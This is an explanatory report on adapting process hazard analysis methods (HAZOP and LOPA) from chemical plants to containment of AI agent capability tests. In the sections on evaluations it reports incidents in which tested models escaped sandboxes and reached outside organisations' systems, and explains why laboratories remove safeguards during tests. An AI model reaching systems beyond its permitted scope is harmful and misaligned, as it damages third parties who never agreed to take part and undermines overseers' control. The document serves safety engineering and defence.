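# Process hazard analysis for risky AI experiments

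## What process hazard analysis is, and why AI tests can be hazardous

Process hazard analysis (PHA) is a structured team review of how a hazardous industrial process could cause harm and what safeguards exist to prevent it. Chemical plants carry out these reviews before start-up and repeat them over the life of the plant. PHA deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than ordinary workplace injuries such as slips. When a reactor overheats and bursts, the cause lies in the chemicals, the equipment and the way people run them, so finding it beforehand takes a team that understands all three. A process hazard is the potential for such an accident, so a tank of flammable liquid under pressure is a hazard even when nothing is leaking.

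Tests of AI agents have recently begun to pose hazards. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Laboratories test agents on hacking and other tasks, often with the usual safeguards switched off. If the containment has a gap, the agent can damage systems whose owners never agreed to take part in the test.

### From a phenol plant to a legal duty

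The best-known PHA method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a design section by section and combines short prompts called guide words, such as NO, MORE or REVERSE, with the properties of each section, such as flow or pressure. The resulting phrases, such as "no flow" and "reverse flow", describe deviations from what the designers intended. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and the safeguards against it.

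The method grew up at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. Process plants were quickly getting bigger in the 1960s, and some of the new ones had problems. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, mentions one that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that ICI abandoned within six months of starting it up. Ken Gee, a production manager, decided to apply "critical examination", a technique then popular at ICI for scrutinising management decisions, to the design of a new phenol plant. According to *Safety first* (2016), an article from the Society of Chemical Industry, three people met three days a week for four months. They first looked for alternatives to each part of the design, and later for deviations from it. Crawley dates this study to 1964, though other accounts put it in 1963. The full method had its first trial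 in 1968, on a boiler plant.

Trevor Kletz did not invent HAZOP, though he is the engineer most often associated with it. Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, quotes him as saying he was too busy running existing plants to take much interest in the new one. He became an advocate after 1968, when ICI made him its first technical safety adviser after accidents at a single site had killed five people in three years. His safety newsletter went to about 30 people at first, and by the time he retired in 1982 it went to several thousand inside and outside ICI.

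People outside ICI could start learning the method in 1974, when the Institution of Chemical Engineers offered its first course with ICI tutors. The course filled up after an explosion that June killed 28 people at a plant in Flixborough, England. According to *ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996*, ICI's response to the disaster also made Kletz a leading figure in process safety worldwide. An industry guide followed in 1977. Kletz's book, published in 1983, was the first formal publication to use the name HAZOP.

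Kletz also concluded that the Flixborough explosion was so destructive because the plant's inefficient process required a large stock of hazardous material, and that a smaller stock would have protected people better than any added device. He titled his 1978 article on the subject "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Engineers now use the term "inherently safer design" for removing or reducing a hazard instead of adding safeguards around it.

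A HAZOP team judges whether the safeguards it has listed are enough, and another team might judge differently. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) adds a rough numerical estimate. The analyst estimates how often a harmful scenario would begin, then multiplies by the chance that each independent safeguard fails when needed. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *LOPA method* traces the idea to the late 1980s, when the US chemical manufacturers' association began to recommend thinking in terms of protective layers. Several companies turned the idea into a calculation during the 1990s, and a 1997 conference led to a textbook in 2001, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

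Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom were principal authors on that textbook, write in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that some companies needed LOPA as a defence against early standards. Those standards would have required automatic shutdown systems of a fixed reliability for a given consequence, with little regard for the safeguards a plant already had. They think industry has probably performed several million of these analyses since then. This origin matters because a calculation that can show a safeguard is missing can also be used to argue that one is unnecessary.

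In the United States, hazard analysis became a legal duty after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where a release from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Congress called for a rule in 1990, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* on 24 February 1992. The rule covers sites that hold listed chemicals above set amounts, such as 100 pounds of phosgene or 15,000 pounds of ammonia solutions.

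The current text, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, is in the government's online edition of federal regulations. It obliges employers to "identify, evaluate, and control" the hazards of each covered process, and it is fairly specific about how:

- Before the analysis starts, the employer must compile written information on the chemicals, the technology and the equipment.
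- The team must include an employee who knows the particular process and someone who knows the method.
- The team must consider earlier incidents, human factors and what follows if the controls fail.
- The employer must resolve the findings, document how, and have a team revalidate the analysis at least every five years.

Alterations in between fall under management of change, the rule that any alteration to a reviewed system needs its own review before use.

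The rule lets employers choose among what-if reviews, checklists, a combination of the two, HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis (which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes), or an equivalent method. LOPA is not on the list, and it usually follows a PHA and takes its scenarios from it. The comparison below covers the five methods that matter most here. In it, "design intent" means what a part of the system is supposed to do, stated precisely enough for a team to name a departure from it.

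| Method | The team's question | What the team ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Does the system meet each item on a list drawn from past experience? | Items met and unmet |
| What-if review | What if this pump stopped, or someone opened the wrong valve? | Answers to the questions the team thought of, with recommendations |
| FMEA | How can each component fail, and what follows? | A table of components, failures and effects |
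| HAZOP | How could each section depart from its design intent? | A record of deviations, with causes, consequences, safeguards and actions |
| LOPA | How often would this one scenario get past every safeguard? | An order-of-magnitude frequency to set against a tolerable one |

An appendix to the rule gives advice on choosing a method. A checklist works well for a stable process but may miss the most recent changes, so an employer might use one for a standard boiler and a HAZOP for the process as a whole. AI tests look more like a changing process, because the model is often new and so are many of the tasks.

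### What surrounds an agent under test

An agentic evaluation measures what an agent can do by giving it a task and recording how far it gets. In cybersecurity, the task is often a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, began with 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has since added tests of whether a model can find new software vulnerabilities. The agent gets a fictional scenario and a goal but no prescribed method.

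The evaluation environment is everything around the agent during the test. It includes the written instructions, the practice machines and the network between them. It also includes parts that are easier to overlook: credentials on the machines, the logging, shared services such as a store of software packages, and the people on duty, who may not be reading the logs. Anthropic often has outside firms build these environments and help run them, so knowledge of the setup can be split between two organisations.

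The sandbox is the isolated computing environment meant to keep a tested agent away from other systems. The scope is the set of systems the agent may touch and actions it may take during the test. People decide the scope and ideally write it down, and the sandbox should enforce it. Where the two do not match, there may be an escape route, which is any path by which the agent's actions can reach systems outside the scope, whether someone left it open by mistake or the agent opened it. This can happen even if the agent itself stays in the sandbox, for example if it publishes a file and strangers run it.

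### Why laboratories remove safeguards

A Claude model on general release comes with monitoring and with classifiers, which are programs that detect and block misuse. Anthropic leaves these off for capability tests because it wants to measure what the underlying model can do. If a classifier stopped the agent halfway through an attack, the score would reflect the strength of the classifier, and the company would still not know what a criminal could achieve by getting around it. It needs to know that to decide which safeguards the released model should have. In the tests that Anthropic describes, the models kept their safety training, but for some other tests the company uses "helpful-only" versions that lack this as well.

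Anthropic calls the practice "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In ordinary use, an attempted cyberattack has to get past classifiers, monitoring and the model's trained tendency to refuse. In a test, only that tendency may remain, and the agent is instructed to attack. Training also helps less than usual because a good exercise includes realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance isn't a clear sign that it is real. Containment therefore has to provide most of the protection that several layers would normally share.

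The hazard in the exercise is the agent, which corresponds to a plant's stock of chemicals. The practice machines are fictional, but the agent brings its abilities into any environment, even one that holds little of value. Some of those abilities are unknown. A chemical company has to record the toxicity and reactivity of its materials before the hazard analysis begins. A laboratory cannot do the equivalent for a new model, because the purpose of the test is to find out what the model can do. The containment therefore has to hold against abilities that nobody has measured yet.

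In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had reached the systems of three organisations through internet access that should not have been available. Meta also had an incident, which its evaluation contractor attributed to the same fault as Anthropic's, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*.

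### The question and its nearest precedents

Could a team find the escape routes by reviewing the environment's design together before such a test? Could the same review help a laboratory decide whether the test is worth running?

Finding unintended paths through a design is close to what ICI developed HAZOP for. But a PHA team considers whether a risk is tolerable and how to reduce it, not the value of the plant's product, so the method does not help a laboratory decide what a test is worth. A laboratory runs an experiment to learn something, and making the experiment safer can make it less informative. Kletz's advice to shrink the hazard would favour a weaker model or a network with no outside connection, but either might prevent the laboratory from learning what it wanted to know. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access gives a test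 against the risks it adds.

A search found no published HAZOP or LOPA of an AI evaluation environment, but it did find related work. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts HAZOP to systems with machine-learned parts and treats each operational function as a section to examine. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP and FMEA among strategies for making systems built on language models safer. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose using HAZOP guide words to challenge the safety analysis of an AI coding agent at a fictional robotics company. They address the decision to deploy an agent, which comes after the tests discussed here.

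Other researchers have used AI to carry out the analysis itself. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios the models produced were semantically valid, and that the safeguards they suggested were skewed heavily towards procedures. On that evidence, a laboratory could not rely on a language model alone to review its test environment.

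Some researchers have preferred other methods to HAZOP for AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Mylius used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions in a whole system instead of deviations in its parts, and presented it as a way to fill gaps that HAZOP and FMEA leave. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues studied AI coding agents working inside a generic AI company. They considered HAZOP but rejected it, saying that it depends on well-defined sections with a clear design intent and does not suit adversarial dynamics.

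The complaint about design intent is weaker for a test environment than for a whole company, because an evaluation is small enough for its designers to state which machines belong to it and whether any of them should reach the internet. The complaint about adversaries applies just as strongly, since in a capture-the-flag exercise an agent searches for a way in.

Carlucci and colleagues also rejected numerical risk models for loss of control. They found no agreed way to break the pathways into steps, no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and no mature measure of how inclined models are to misbehave. LOPA needs similar numbers. Laboratories have somewhat more data on test escapes, because escapes have happened and records of past runs exist. Anthropic's search covered 141,006 runs. However, those runs involved particular models in particular environments, so a rate estimated from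 them may not hold for a more capable successor.

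## How a HAZOP study finds deviations from design intent

A HAZOP requires an accurate description of the system and a group of people who between them know how it works, but not failure rates. The main international standard for the method is IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the current edition in 2016 as an application guide, so it mostly gives recommendations. A company has to follow it only if a regulator, a contract or the company's own rules require it.

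### From drawings to deviations

A HAZOP study starts with documents. For a chemical plant, the main one is the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of the pipes, vessels, valves and instruments. IEC treats an accurate and complete description of the design as a prerequisite, and calls for the team to have any errors corrected before the examination begins. The team will probably not examine a pipe that the drawing omits. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), written for hazardous sites in that Australian state, also recommends having layout drawings, safety data sheets and operating procedures to hand, and visiting a similar plant if one exists.

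The study leader usually divides the system into nodes, sections that the team examines one at a time. On a continuous plant, a node is generally a length of pipe or a vessel. The IEC calls a node a "part", and a node can also be a step in a procedure, a signal in a control system or even a clause in a contract. Small nodes suit complex or dangerous systems, while larger ones let a team finish a simple system faster. Primatech, an American consultancy that trains HAZOP leaders and sells software for the studies, warns that merging lines and vessels into "super nodes" to save time can make a team miss scenarios. It also recommends "global nodes" for events that affect many sections at once, such as a power cut.

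For each node, the designer explains the design intent, and the team breaks it down into properties, which chemical engineers usually call parameters. The familiar ones are flow, pressure, temperature and composition, but a material's source, its destination and what someone does to it are also properties.

The properties form the columns of a grid and the guide words form the rows. Each cell is a possible deviation, but some cells stay empty because a combination such as "no temperature" means nothing. A team can work down the columns or along the rows and should in principle get the same results.

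The team asks a fixed series of questions about each deviation that makes sense. Kletz put them plainly in ICI's *Safety Newsletter No. 96*, from February 1977: could there be more flow than normal, what could cause it, what would the consequences be, and how could they be prevented? Teams now also list the safeguards that already exist. If the safeguards seem good enough, the team moves on. Otherwise it records an action and names the person responsible for it.

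The purpose of the meeting is to find problems, and the NSW Department of Planning advises teams to put off any they cannot solve quickly. After the last guide word, the leader marks the line on the drawing as finished and picks another. Once a section of the plant is done, the team reviews it again with broader prompts such as start-up, shutdown, breakdown and fire.

### A tank delivery, worked through

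Suppose a site keeps solvent in a 50-cubic-metre tank, and a road tanker delivers more through a hose, a pump and a fixed line. The node is everything between the tanker and the tank. The design intent is to move 30 cubic metres of solvent into the tank at 20 cubic metres an hour, while the displaced air leaves through the vent at the same rate. The transfer should start only if the tank holds 10 cubic metres or less. It should take 90 minutes and leave the tank no more than 80 per cent full.

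The table below lists the seven basic guide words and IEC's four additional words for timing and order, each with a deviation it might produce here.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example from the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| NO | None of the intent happens | No solvent flows |
| MORE | A quantity is too large | More solvent arrives than the tank can hold |
| LESS | A quantity is too small | Solvent trickles in and the delivery overruns |
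| AS WELL AS | All of the intent happens, plus something else | Water arrives with the solvent |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent happens | The solvent arrives without its stabiliser |
| REVERSE | The opposite of the intent happens | Solvent flows from the tank towards the tanker |
| OTHER THAN | Something quite different happens instead | A different liquid arrives |
| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | The driver starts pumping before the day shift arrives |
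| LATE | Too late by the clock | The tanker arrives when only one operator is on duty |
| BEFORE | Too soon in the sequence | The driver opens the tanker's valve, then connects the hose |
| AFTER | Too late in the sequence | The operator checks the tank's level once pumping has begun |

IEC lets a team use additional guide words if it chooses them before the examination. Primatech's *HAZOP Fundamentals* (2018) discourages this on the grounds that the standard words can generate any conceivable deviation. That may be true, but largely because OTHER THAN covers almost anything. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, who surveyed ten companies that run offshore installations for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, point out that such catch-all words are hard to apply thoroughly. How well a team covers the possible deviations depends on how well the team and its leader interpret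 these words.

The tank in the example has one level sensor, which supplies both the gauge on the operator's panel and a high-level alarm. The vent can pass 30 cubic metres of air an hour. The line has a check valve, which should let liquid through in one direction only. Five rows of the team's worksheet might look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
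| No flow | The operator leaves the tank's inlet valve shut | The pump overheats and its seal leaks solvent | The operator watches the flow meter | Fit a device that stops the pump at low flow |
| More flow | The site installs a pump that delivers 60 cubic metres an hour | Air cannot escape fast enough, and the tank splits | The vent, which is too small for this pump | Check the vent before anyone changes the pump |
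| More quantity | The tank still holds 25 cubic metres when the tanker arrives | Five cubic metres overflow and may catch fire | Level gauge; high-level alarm | Fit a switch with its own sensor that stops the pump at high level |
| Reverse flow | The pump stops and the check valve sticks open | Solvent runs back and spills when the driver disconnects the hose | The check valve, which nobody inspects | Inspect the valve regularly; shut the inlet valve before disconnecting |
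| Other than solvent | The depot loads the wrong product | The liquid reacts with the tank's contents and gives off heat | The operator reads the delivery papers | Test a sample before unloading |

Filling in the "more quantity" row takes knowledge from several people. Someone from operations mentions that production sometimes stops for a day, so the tank may be half full when the next delivery comes. At 20 cubic metres an hour, it would then overflow after 75 minutes. The instrument engineer points out that the gauge and the alarm share a sensor, so if it sticks, the operator sees a normal reading and hears no alarm. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. In the NSW Department of Planning's worked example of an imaginary refinery, the team likewise asks for high-level alarms that are independent of the level controllers.

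The "more flow" row resembles an accident described in ICI's newsletter. A tank had a three-inch vent, just big enough for a pump that drew out 30 cubic metres an hour. Someone connected a pump with a capacity of 65 cubic metres an hour, nobody checked the vent, and the tank collapsed inwards. The operators were amazed that the vent had been too small.

An action can also create a new hazard. In the refinery example, the team suggests a surge tank to give hot oil room to expand. The tank would need a vent, which could let in moisture from the air, and reheating the oil could then cause a steam explosion. The team therefore adds a recommendation to consider filling the space above the oil with nitrogen. According to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), the current standard advises teams to return to a finished node, if necessary,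 when a change elsewhere affects it.

### Why the design intent has to be precise

If the designer had written only "fill the tank from the tanker", the team could still have asked about more flow or less flow. But without a stated starting level to deviate from, it might well have missed the half-full tank. Similarly, the clause about air makes flow through the vent a separate property, which the team can combine with NO to ask what could block the vent.

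ICI's newsletter also describes a tank of liquid that tended to polymerise, or turn solid, so ICI always added an inhibitor. Some of the liquid evaporated and condensed on the roof without the inhibitor, and the polymer that formed there almost blocked the vent. Staff regularly inspected the vent by looking through it, but the polymer was transparent. A HAZOP team might have found this problem by applying PART OF to the liquid's composition and asking where in the tank the inhibitor could be missing. But the team would have had to think of the vapour, which "part of composition" does not obviously suggest.

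Working through the guide words by rote misses deviations. Primatech's *HAZOP Practices to Avoid* describes teams that pick deviations for each node from a standard checklist without first working out what the node should do. They find "no flow" and "high pressure" easily. But "as well as flow" means nothing until someone asks what else could happen while the liquid is flowing. One answer is a chemical reaction that blocks the pipe. Kletz made a similar complaint about hazard checklists in 1977. People do not spot hazards that are missing from the list, and if the list keeps growing, it eventually becomes so long that they are reluctant to use it.

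A HAZOP study can be incomplete even with a precise intent and an imaginative team. Rushton and colleagues note that a team can consider the right deviation and fail to recognise one of its causes. The method partly makes up for this because the same scenario often comes up under several guide words, which gives the team another chance to notice the cause. But the repetition is also tedious, and bored people suggest fewer causes.

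### The same overflow in an FMEA and in a brainstorm

A team doing an FMEA of the tank system would start by asking how the pump, the valves and the level sensor can each fail. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the operator sees the wrong level and the alarm does not sound, so the tank overflows. An FMEA may well reveal the shared sensor sooner than a HAZOP. But the tank can also overflow when every component is working, because it was already half full when the tanker arrived, and then the FMEA team has no failed component to start from. The HAZOP team starts from "more quantity" and works back to any cause, so it can find both the faulty sensor and the leftover solvent.

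The NSW Department of Planning says that a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is good at finding important single failures but poor at finding combinations of failures, and that it does not usually consider human operators separately. An FMEA also requires a list of the ways each component can fail. Engineers have such lists for pumps and valves but generally not for software.

In an open brainstorm, someone might mention overfilling in the first minute, or the group might spend an hour on the danger of the tanker driving off with its hose attached. That danger is real, and a HAZOP could miss it because the drawing shows pipes, not moving vehicles. The current edition of IEC 61882 partly addresses this weakness by suggesting extra prompts, such as access and maintenance, and a final common-sense check against a checklist.

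A HAZOP is a kind of brainstorm, but unlike an open one, it has a grid that shows the team what it has yet to discuss. If the team records every deviation, a later reader can also tell whether the team considered reverse flow, for example, and dismissed it, or never thought of it. Many teams save time by recording only the deviations that need attention, which leaves the reader without this information. The NSW Department of Planning accepts this practice in most cases but insists that teams always record the safeguards, so that nobody later removes one without knowing what it was for.

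### The team and its leader

For a new chemical plant, the NSW Department of Planning suggests a HAZOP team of five to eight people, including a leader, the design and process engineers, the electrical and instrument engineers, and preferably the manager who will run the plant. At least one member must have enough authority to approve changes, including expensive ones. The first edition of IEC 61882 (2001) said that teams generally have at least four people and rarely more than seven. The 2016 edition gives no number and instead calls for a team that covers all the relevant areas of knowledge.

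The leader should know the method well. Under the New South Wales guidance, the leader should also be independent of the plant's operator. Leaders plan the study, choose the applicable combinations of guide words and properties in advance, keep the discussion moving and make sure nobody takes shortcuts. They do not have to find the hazards themselves, and the 2016 edition of the IEC standard describes their job as facilitating the study, where the earlier edition described it as conducting the study. The 2016 edition also calls for an atmosphere of critical thinking instead of a positive one. IEC prefers a separate recorder, though many leaders take their own notes.

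People who know a system well tend to share assumptions about it. Primatech therefore suggests that the team include a senior engineer who has never worked on the process, and appoint a devil's advocate to look for evidence against what the team believes.

A HAZOP study takes a lot of time. Primatech estimates two hours for a simple node and four to six or more for a complex one, in sessions of three to six hours. At that rate, a team of six would spend at least 240 person-hours on 20 simple nodes. The New South Wales guidance recommends half-day sessions where possible because the work becomes tedious.

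At the end of the study, the leader and a manager should sign off the report. IEC also calls for the completed study to match the final design and for someone to review it regularly in case the design or the hazards have changed.

### Written procedures and computer-controlled systems

Running an AI evaluation is more like making a batch of chemicals to a recipe than keeping a steady flow through a pipe. Staff build the environment, start the agent, stop it and clear up, and software carries out many of the steps. ICI's method had to change before it could handle either recipes or software. Lihou (1990) describes how study leaders adapted it for clients in the chemical, offshore and water industries.

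In a HAZOP of a procedure, each step becomes a node. Its properties include the action, the object, the quantity and the place in the sequence. Guide words about timing matter much more than they do for a continuous process. The same pipe may have a different intent at each step, since a valve that has to be open while a vessel fills may have to be shut while the vessel heats. The NSW Department of Planning therefore recommends a study leader with experience of batch processes.

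An accident reported in ICI's newsletter shows what a HAZOP study looks for. An operator was supposed to add 104 grams of an ingredient but added 104 kilograms. The instruction sheet gave the quantity as "0.104 kg" in a column where all the others were in tonnes. A team applying the guide word MORE to that quantity would have asked how someone could add too much, and the instruction sheet would have been a good place to look for the answer.

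Teams studying procedures often confuse deviations with their causes or consequences. In one of Primatech's examples, a maintenance step is to replace a check valve, and the guide word REVERSE gives the deviation "valve installed backwards". A beginner might instead write "improper maintenance", which is the cause. If the step is to replace a gasket, OTHER THAN gives "gasket of the wrong specification", and the leak that follows is the consequence. A team that writes down "leak" as the deviation may never ask how the wrong gasket came to be there. Primatech also criticises IEC 61882, the international HAZOP standard, for confusing guide words with deviations in a worked example added in the 2016 edition, about a procedure for sounding train horns.

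Companies also differ in how they handle start-up, shutdown and maintenance. Rushton and colleagues found that some studied these periods separately, while others included them in the review of normal operation. The researchers considered some of the companies' procedures deficient, and they expected these periods to be distinctly more hazardous than normal operation.

Faults in a plant's computerised control system tend to show up because it is in use all day, but its safety system may not be needed for months, so a fault there can go unnoticed until an emergency. Electronics also make common-cause failures more likely, because a single faulty input card can cut off several controls and readings at once. The NSW Department of Planning recommends a separate computer HAZOP, or CHAZOP, when the control system is complex enough. It considers this particularly valuable when a contractor has supplied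 the system as a package, and it regards the plant's HAZOP as incomplete until someone has reviewed the electronics.

Code has no pressure or temperature, so a HAZOP study of software has to examine other properties. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes a scheme that uses qualities such as accuracy, capacity and robustness, and replaces the guide words with longer guide phrases. The phrases for functionality include ones for a function that runs when its trigger conditions are not met and a function that continues after it should have stopped.

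A Korean project used a version of this scheme on the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The most serious hazard was that the software would fail to trigger a shutdown when one was needed. The team asked 20 questions about each of the 19 modules that could contribute to this failure, 380 in all. One question was what would happen if a sensor reading fell below its possible range. The module that watches for low coolant flow handled such a reading correctly, but only after it had finished all its other logical operations. The team judged that this did not affect safety but made the system work poorly, and suggested triggering the shutdown earlier in the sequence. Teikari reports that the project then used fault trees to trace the exact errors in the parts of the design that the HAZOP had identified as suspect.

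## How layers of protection analysis counts safeguards

A HAZOP worksheet lists the safeguards against each deviation, and a team can then use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate whether those safeguards are enough. Most inputs are round figures such as 0.1 or 0.01, so the estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

A LOPA starts from a scenario that a HAZOP or similar review has already found. The HAZOP worksheet supplies the cause, the consequence and a list of possible safeguards, but it rarely gives much detail on how severe the consequence would be, according to *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009). The group, made up of British regulators and fuel companies, wrote this guidance after a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, England, in 2005 and the vapour exploded. If the HAZOP team missed a scenario,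 nobody calculates its frequency, and a site can meet all its numerical targets with no protection against it.

Teams usually apply layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to only some of their scenarios. Bridges, Dowell and Massello consider it unnecessary where a team can reach a reasonable decision by judgement alone (*Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events*, 2026).

### The formula

A LOPA scenario pairs one initiating event with one consequence. The basic formula is:

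f = f₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₘ

- f₀ is the frequency of the initiating event, which is the failure or action that starts the scenario. Its unit is times per year.
- Each PFD, or probability of failure on demand, is the chance that one independent protection layer fails when the plant needs it. An independent protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the scenario by itself, whatever started it and whatever else has failed, and that staff can test.
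- Each P is a conditional modifier, the probability of some circumstance that the harm depends on but that is not a safeguard. Examples are calm weather, or a person standing nearby.
- f is how often the team should expect the consequence, again in times per year.

The team then compares f with the tolerable frequency that the company set in advance for consequences of that severity. If f is higher, dividing it by the tolerable frequency gives the additional risk reduction the plant needs.

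### A tank overfill

Suppose the solvent site from the HAZOP example builds a larger tank that a pipeline fills continuously. A controller reads the level and adjusts the inlet valve. If the level gets too high, an alarm sounds and the operator closes a second valve by hand. If it rises further, an automatic shut-off with its own sensor and valve closes the line. The team assumes, pessimistically, that every overflow would catch fire and kill someone, so it uses no conditional modifiers.

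| Step | Value | Frequency that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The level control fails | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| The operator fails to respond to the alarm | PFD 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| The automatic shut-off fails | PFD 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |

The harmful event therefore has an expected frequency of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year. Among 10,000 such tanks, about one would overflow each year.

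The three input values are typical ones from Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a training course by the consultancy Kenexis. The course gives 0.00001 a year as the target frequency for an accident that kills one person. The tank's accident frequency is ten times that. To meet the target, the site could add another independent layer with a PFD of 0.1, make the shut-off ten times more reliable, or install a level control that fails once a century.

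Typical values are convenient but describe an average plant. The Process Safety Leadership Group prefers data from the actual operation, or at least a similar one, and warns that equipment may perform considerably worse on site than in a manufacturer's tests.

### When two safeguards share a sensor

Now suppose that the alarm shares a sensor with the level control, much as it did with the gauge in the HAZOP example. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps the inlet open and the alarm doesn't sound. The alarm's PFD for this initiating event is therefore 1, and the calculated frequency becomes 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. The site now needs a hundredfold reduction instead of a tenfold one, although its list of safeguards is the same.

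The formula is wrong for common-cause failures like this one because it assumes that safeguards fail independently. The chance that two safeguards both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*, but LOPA uses the second safeguard's ordinary PFD for that last number.

In the simplest form of LOPA, any shared component costs the safeguard all its credit. A more careful team might split the initiating event by cause. If half the level control's failures come from the sensor and half from a stuck inlet valve, the alarm still works in the second half:

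(0.05 × 1 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.00055 a year

That is 55 times the target instead of 100. The alarm gets credit in the second half only because the operator can close a different valve. If the operator had to use the valve that had just stuck, the alarm would not help.

Layers with separate sensors can still fail together. Suppose one technician calibrates the sensors for both the alarm and the shut-off, and the same mistake makes both sensors wrong on one demand in 200. The chance that both layers fail rises from 0.001 to about 0.006, and the expected frequency of the accident rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0006 a year. Even a rare shared fault can be more likely than two independent failures at once. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) gives other examples of "almost" independent layers, such as those that share compressed air, electricity or cooling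 water.

The tank at Buncefield had a similar weakness. Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield* describes a gauge that let staff monitor the filling and an independent switch meant to stop it automatically at a high level. The gauge stuck. According to a diagram by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the alarms took their signals from the gauge, so they were effectively disabled too. The independent switch was in the wrong position and did not work either.

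### A vapour recovery unit with nothing independent

*Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a safety notice from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a more extreme case. When a fuel terminal fills a road tanker, petrol vapour comes out, and a vapour recovery unit traps it in a vessel of carbon. A liquid absorbent flows from a storage tank to the unit and back.

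At one such unit, the control system failed and left the valves on the absorbent's inlet and outlet lines open. Liquid from the storage tank flowed under its own pressure through the carbon vessel and out of the stack that normally releases clean air. The overfill prevention system depended on the same control system and failed with it. The over-temperature protection and emergency shutdown also depended on it, and the unit had no separate shut-off valves that anyone could close remotely. The release could have caused a serious fire and explosion.

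In a LOPA of this scenario, the overfill prevention and the emergency shutdown should each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1. An analyst who treated them as independent layers and gave each a PFD of 0.1 would have underestimated the scenario's frequency by a factor of 100.

HSE told operators to examine how their units' control systems were built and to compare the equipment with the drawings and any HAZOP or LOPA. A worksheet name such as "emergency shutdown" describes a safeguard's purpose, but the team has to trace the wiring to learn what the safeguard depends on.

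### The tests a safeguard must pass

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses four criteria to decide whether a safeguard gets credit. The failure examples below are for the solvent tank.

| Criterion | What it requires | A safeguard that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | It can prevent this particular consequence by itself | A wall around the tank, which holds spilt liquid but does not stop the vapour spreading |
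| Independent | Neither the initiating event nor another layer's failure can disable it | An alarm that uses the level control's sensor |
| Dependable | The team has a basis for its PFD, which is usually 0.1 or better | An alarm that leaves the operator two minutes to find the valve |
| Auditable | Staff can test it throughout its life | A shut-off valve that nobody can close to see whether it works |

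To stop an accident, a layer has to detect the problem, determine what to do and do it in time. The Process Safety Leadership Group therefore does not count a high-level alarm as a complete layer, even if it has its own sensor. The layer consists of the alarm, the operator, whatever they use to communicate, and the valve or pump that stops the flow. Purdue University's course requires someone to be at the alarm's location at all times, with a procedure to follow and about 20 minutes to act. It also lets a team take credit for the operator only once, because two alarms that call the same person will both go unanswered if that person is asleep.

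Primatech points out that a safeguard that passes the tests in one scenario can fail them in another. For example, the tank's alarm may count when a valve sticks but not when the alarm's own sensor sticks. So the team has to repeat the tests for each initiating event.

Safeguards can also lose their independence or reliability after the analysis. Bridges and colleagues list seven attributes of a protection layer, including management of change and "access security", meaning controls that stop people from altering the layer by accident or without permission. For example, a shut-off with a PFD of 0.01 during the study has a PFD of 1 if someone later bypasses it for maintenance and forgets to reconnect it.

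### Why training, warnings and procedures rarely count

People often list training as a safeguard in a HAZOP, but Purdue University's course teaches LOPA teams not to count it as a layer. Training makes an operator more likely to respond correctly to an alarm, but it cannot itself detect a high level or close a valve. The PFD of 0.1 for operator response already assumes a trained operator, so counting training separately would count the same benefit twice. The course also excludes preventive maintenance, presumably for a similar reason, because a pump's failure rate already reflects how well the site maintains it.

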